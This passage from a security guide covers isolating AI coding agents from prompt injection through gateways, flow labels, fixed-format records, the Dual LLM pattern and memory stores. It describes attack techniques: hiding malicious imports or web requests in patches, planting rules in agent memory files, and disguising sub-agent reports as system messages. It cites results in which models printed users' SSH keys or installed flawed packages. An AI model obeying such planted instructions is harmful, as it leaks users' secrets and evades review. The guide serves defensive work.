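If each repository has its own tag, an agent that has read a private library and the private program that uses it can't change either, because its secrecy label contains both tags and each repository has only one. This is safe, but it prevents the ordinary work that made the one-repository rule inconvenient. Microsoft's labels allow all 66 private combinations, but they would also let a contractor's agent copy one client's code into another client's repository.

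As a compromise, GitHub's gateway can use one tag for all of an owner's private repositories. The developer's own projects can then share data, while a client's repositories under another owner have a different tag. A contractor who keeps two clients' code under one account would have to move it into separate accounts to give each client a different tag.

Integrity labels have a similar drawback. Once an agent has read a newcomer's bug report, the write rule forbids it to change anything that requires approved content, including pacman's main branch. It can still propose a fix if the gateway treats an unreviewed pull request as low-integrity content, since a maintainer has to approve the change before it becomes trusted code. The rule would block a workflow in which the agent merges its own bug fixes, but that restriction is probably a good one.

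Teams can measure some of these drawbacks before they commit to a setting. GitHub's gateway logs every item it removes, with the tool, the author and the reason. GitHub Next suggests starting with the "approved" minimum, then checking the log for anything the workflow needed but didn't get.

### One program with every key

A gateway that holds the credentials for GitHub, email and chat is an attractive target. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the gateway, the firewall and the proxy for model traffic as privileged containers. It says that if this layer fails, the protections above it may fail too.

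GitHub's instructions also give the gateway access to Docker's control socket, and so to the host, because the gateway has to start MCP servers. Docker's example does the same. On GitHub's service, the host is a virtual machine for automated jobs. If a developer runs the gateway on a laptop, a flaw in the gateway could expose everything the pacman container was meant to hide.

GitHub's reference monitor is simple. It compares sets of tags regardless of their meaning, so adding a new service requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. The monitor could realistically meet Anderson's condition that people must be able to check all of it. But the gateway around it also starts containers, translates between protocols and stores large results on disk. The guards also have to interpret each service's data correctly, because the monitor can't correct for wrong tags.

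Anthropic's and Docker's proxies have both had flaws that could have leaked files or keys, and there is little reason to expect a gateway to have fewer.

Where the MCP servers run also matters. GitHub's specification requires the gateway to run local servers in containers rather than start them directly as commands. Docker runs local servers on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox's virtual machine, unless an administrator forbids it. A hijacked agent that finds a flaw in such a server could reach the developer's files through a call the gateway permits.

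Even so, the usual setup without a gateway is worse for most users, because a hijacked agent can often read the credentials directly. With a gateway, the attacker has to find a flaw in it or settle for the calls it allows. The developer can limit the damage from a flaw by giving the gateway the same narrow credentials a careful user would give the agent: a token for pacman alone, and a login to a mailbox that receives bug reports but no mail from the accountant.

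## How can work that needs several repositories or accounts still be done?

Suppose pacman sends its high scores to a private service called scores, which uses a private library called names to tidy up players' names. If the developer renames a function in names, every line in scores that calls it has to change too. With one repository per session, the rename takes two sessions, two access tokens and two pull requests, and neither session can test the two changes together.

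Browsing tasks have the same problem. An agent that updates a supplier's details in a logged-in purchasing system may need to find the supplier's new address on the open web. The login belongs in one browser profile and the search in another, so someone has to copy the address from the second profile to the first.

A developer could instead widen the agent's access by mounting the folder with all fifteen repositories, creating a token for the whole account, or logging in to the purchasing system from the open profile. Each takes about a minute, but the extra access often outlasts the task. If the token still covers every repository when the agent next reads pacman's issues, all 36 pairs of attacker-writable source and secret exist again. The GitLost workflow could publish a private file only because it had a credential of this kind.

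There are safer ways to pass work between sessions, though each of them lets something through.

### Grouping repositories

The simplest option is to put both repositories, names and scores, in the same session. This adds little risk if the same people can read both and the same people can write to both. Text the agent copies from one to the other then reaches nobody new, and anyone who could plant instructions in one could already plant them in the other.

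If the developer treats all 12 private repositories as one group, the agent can again work on any two of them together (66 possible pairs), but still can't combine a public repository with a private one (36 pairs). A contractor with seven private repositories for one client and five for another would need two groups, which allow 21 + 10 = 31 of the 66 pairs and forbid the 35 that mix clients.

It is still better to group only the repositories a task needs, because a hijacked session can damage everything in its group. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, lets the agent read only `myorg/*`, which covers every repository the organisation owns. This groups repositories by owner instead of by who can read them, so one session could include both the public pacman repository and the private scores repository.

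The list of people with access can also be misleading. If the `names` repository publishes its documentation on a public website, anything the agent writes to the documentation folder may become public.

### Carrying a patch by hand

When two repositories have different readers, a developer can carry a change between them. One session produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, and the developer reads it before applying it to the other repository. The second session receives only the patch from the first session's context.

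Anything the developer overlooks gets through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes two tricks that are hard to catch. A hijacked agent that can't install a malicious package can add a line that imports it, and the developer may then install the package when the program fails to build. An agent that can't contact the attacker's server can put the web request in the code, so that the developer's computer sends it later.

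An attacker can also use a code comment in a patch to give instructions to the next agent, even in characters that don't show on a reviewer's screen. Careful reading works for a ten-line patch but not a thousand-line one. Whatever the patch's length, the developer should check new imports, new web addresses and any settings file that another program might run after the session.

### Sending data in a fixed format

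The session working on scores needs only the function's new name and the types of its inputs, not the whole patch to names. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an interface of this kind, in which a separate model converts untrusted code or documentation into a formal description, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive strict formatting. That is probably right for long instructions, but a short one such as `run_install_script_first` would fit within the limit.

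Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow no free text at all. Only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list written in advance can cross from the untrusted side. They apply this to an agent that fixes bugs from public issues:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and the code. It fills in a record with the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given by a file number and line numbers.
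2. A planner that never sees the report uses the record to write three possible plans.
3. A judge that does see the report chooses a plan, but can return only its number.
4. A privileged agent writes the fix in a clean copy of the repository, using only the record and the chosen plan.

The researchers tested this on 180 real bug reports, adding an instruction to create an unrelated file. They report that no attack succeeded, mainly because of the design, since a line number can't contain an instruction. They describe the agent's remaining usefulness as "strong, non-trivial".

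But a malicious report could give a wrong number that sends the privileged agent to the wrong file or makes the judge choose the worst plan. Jacob and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that use misleading values like these, so someone still has to check the fix.

A fixed format doesn't automatically keep secrets in, either. A record with 8 possible components, 10 types of bug and one yes-or-no field has

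8 × 10 × 2 = 160

possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits of information. A whole number with no upper limit could carry an entire password. Any record that passes from a private session to a public one therefore needs a narrow range for every field and a limit on how many records the session can send.

### The Dual LLM pattern

A second model with no tools can read untrusted text on behalf of the model that acts. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that takes the user's request and uses tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but can't do anything else. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

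1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

Instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the model that has tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports this pattern and also lets the main model retrieve the hidden text, in which case the model's context takes on the text's labels.

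The pattern protects the choice of actions better than the data those actions use. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a malicious document, it may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the message there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by recording where each value came from and who may read it, then checking those records before every tool call. These checks are like the gateway's flow rules, but apply to single values instead of whole sessions.

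*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the pattern can't help when untrusted text specifies the steps, as when a bug report explains how to reproduce the bug. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), designs that fix the plan in advance suit long software tasks poorly, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and changing its approach.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and an attacker's text might still persuade the user to paste encoded private data into a website. His verdict is fair for a general assistant but too harsh for a narrow job like sorting issues, where the quarantined model can choose its answer from a fixed list.

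### Holding writes until software has checked them

GitHub's workflows give an agent only a read-only token. They hold its comments and other changes, such as new issues or pull requests, for checking before a separate job posts them. GitHub calls this system safe outputs.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks. The job first checks the request's structure and whether the agent has exceeded its limit for that type of action. It then cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites if the team has set a list of approved ones, and checks the target repository. The agent can write only to the repository where the workflow runs, unless the team lists others.

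A hijacked agent can still request a well-formed comment that contains harmful or private content. The limits also apply to each run separately, so if a workflow may post one comment per run, an attacker who opens twenty issues could cause twenty comments, unless the team also uses GitHub's setting that caps how often each user can trigger the workflow.

GitHub's code changes in July 2026 suggested a new guard against private data reaching public places, and the October specification confirms it. The guard is on by default, and strict mode now rejects every exception, including the lists that the July version accepted. But the specification is a working draft, and it says the default applies to "private workflows". GitLost's workflow ran in a public repository, so the default may not cover similar cases, and testing a workflow with a harmless private file is still worthwhile.

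GitHub's threat check has a mode that warns instead of blocking. In this mode, GitHub still posts some flagged outputs, such as replies to review comments, with a caution notice. The notice can alert readers to bad advice, but it doesn't prevent a secret in the reply from leaking.

### Memory that carries an attack forward

Memory can pass text between sessions without anyone deciding to send it. Coding agents load instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` at the start of each session, and many also keep notes. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent can record a stranger's instruction among its own rules or its user's preferences. The agent may then follow that instruction in later sessions, even if the web page it came from no longer exists.

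In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted malicious rules in such files and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule in ten trials.

| Model | Add code that prints the user's private SSH key | Install a package version with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
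| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Ten trials give only rough rates, and each rule was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But the results show that a model can recognise an attack without removing it. When the researchers ran several sessions in a row, Opus refused the SSH rule every time but always left it in the file, where a weaker model might follow it later. Haiku followed the rule in 60% of first sessions and in every later session, because by then the project contained code that printed the key.

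GPT-5.2's zero for the flawed package is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model didn't recognise the rule as malicious. It moved the rule to `AGENTS.md`, which loads in every session, and told the user to install the package.

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can get text into these files. Gadgil and colleagues say that untrusted text rarely made agents overwrite them, but they tried this only in an early exploration and left it out of the study. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) presents an attack designed for this purpose, with average injection success rates of 66.9% against Claude Code and 73.7% against OpenClaw, another agent. These results are better evidence of what a determined attacker can do. In the same paper, a defensive prompt greatly reduced the number of malicious notes agents saved, but gave little protection once a note was in memory.

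Filters that look for commands can miss some of these notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a document that presents re-entering a Wi-Fi password at a certain web address as standard procedure. The agent saves this as network policy, although the document contains no command.

Deleting an agent's memory after every session is the safest option. For agents that need their notes, GitHub keeps separate stores for the integrity levels "merged", "approved", "unapproved" and "none". Each run writes only to the store for its own minimum level but can also read the more trusted stores. An agent that triages strangers' issues at level "none" can therefore use the maintainers' notes, but an agent at level "approved" cannot read what the triage agent writes.

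This design has two weaknesses. GitHub's software imports older notes that have no level as "merged", so a malicious note from before the upgrade would gain the highest level of trust. Teams should delete old notes before upgrading. The levels also don't keep information secret. If a trusted run saves details from a private repository, a less trusted run can read them and might include them in a public comment.

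### Reports from sub-agents

An agent can delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. Anthropic notes that this can keep untrusted text away from the main agent if the sub-agents return only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a web page, an attacker who hijacks the sub-agent gains that extra trust.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Filters on incoming text don't help because they never check these internal messages. One technique is to format a report like a message from the system so that the receiving agent gives it more weight.

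*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a main agent that received reports from two sub-agents on an untrusted file. One had checked the file without running it, which was enough for the task. The other had used a riskier check, and the main agent treated its report as authoritative. The file was harmless, but according to the paper, the same rule would have led the agent to run a malicious file.

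The software around the agents should label a sub-agent's report as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the sub-agent read. It should also give the sub-agent its own workspace, because a sub-agent with the main agent's files and credentials can do as much damage as the main agent.

### One bug, from public issue to team message

Suppose a player opens an issue on pacman because the game crashes when a name contains an accent. The cause is in the private scores service. The developer wants an agent to find out whether others have had the problem, fix it and tell the team. The browser profiles below are from the developer's earlier setup. Each agent session also needs a limited key for its model.

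| Step | Session | Browser profile | Credentials | Label | What stops a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Triage | None | Read-only token for pacman | Public, untrusted | The session has no private data |
| Search the web | Research | Open, newly cleared | None | Public, untrusted | The profile has no logins and the session has no private code |
| Write the fix | Coding, in a container | None | Token for scores and names, held by the gateway | Private, trusted | Egress control blocks other addresses, and the gateway refuses public writes |
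| **Review and merge: a person decides** | No agent | Personal | The developer's own login | Private, awaiting approval | The developer checks the code for hidden web requests and new packages |
| Tell the team | Messaging | None | Token that can post in one channel, held by the gateway | Readable by people with access to scores | The gateway compares the channel's members with the permitted readers |

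The triage session can't see scores, so it can't suggest a file or line. It chooses a component and a type of bug from fixed lists, and states whether the issue includes steps to reproduce the crash. With 8 components, 10 types and a yes-or-no answer about the steps, the record has 160 possible values. An ordinary program rejects anything else. If the issue hijacks the triage agent, the attacker can choose among those values but can't pass on free text.

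The developer writes the search query from the record. The research session returns one of the packages that scores already uses, or "none", and says whether a newer version fixes the crash. A malicious page could make the session return the wrong answer, but couldn't introduce the name of a new package. The search happens before any work on the private code so that no private text can end up in the query. If the coding agent later needs to look up an error message, the developer should rewrite the question without private details and start a new research session.

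Under the strict flow rules, a record based on a stranger's issue would remain untrusted, and so would the coding session that reads it. Trusting the record once it passes the format check is a deliberate exception. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that information-flow systems often need such exceptions to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine them closely. Reviewers can easily examine this one by reading the complete lists of permitted values.

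The coding session can test names and scores together because the same people can read and write both. It can reach only the gateway and the model provider, through a proxy that rejects any model key except the session's own. The agent could still be hijacked by instructions in a customer's email that someone may have pasted into one of the private repositories. It could then damage its own copy of the code or propose a bad change, but the gateway holds the change as a pull request.

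A person has to approve the merge because a label can't show that a fix is correct. The record may have pointed the agent to the wrong component, or the agent may have added code that would later make a web request from the company's servers. The developer reads the change, runs the tests in the container and decides whether to merge it.

The messaging session receives only the title of the merged change and a link to it. If everyone in the team's channel has access to scores, the gateway can post the message without asking the developer. If the channel includes an outside designer, the gateway should ask first, even though the session has read only trusted text.

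The player is still waiting for an answer on the public issue. The developer should write that reply personally, because writing it means deciding which facts about a private service can become public.
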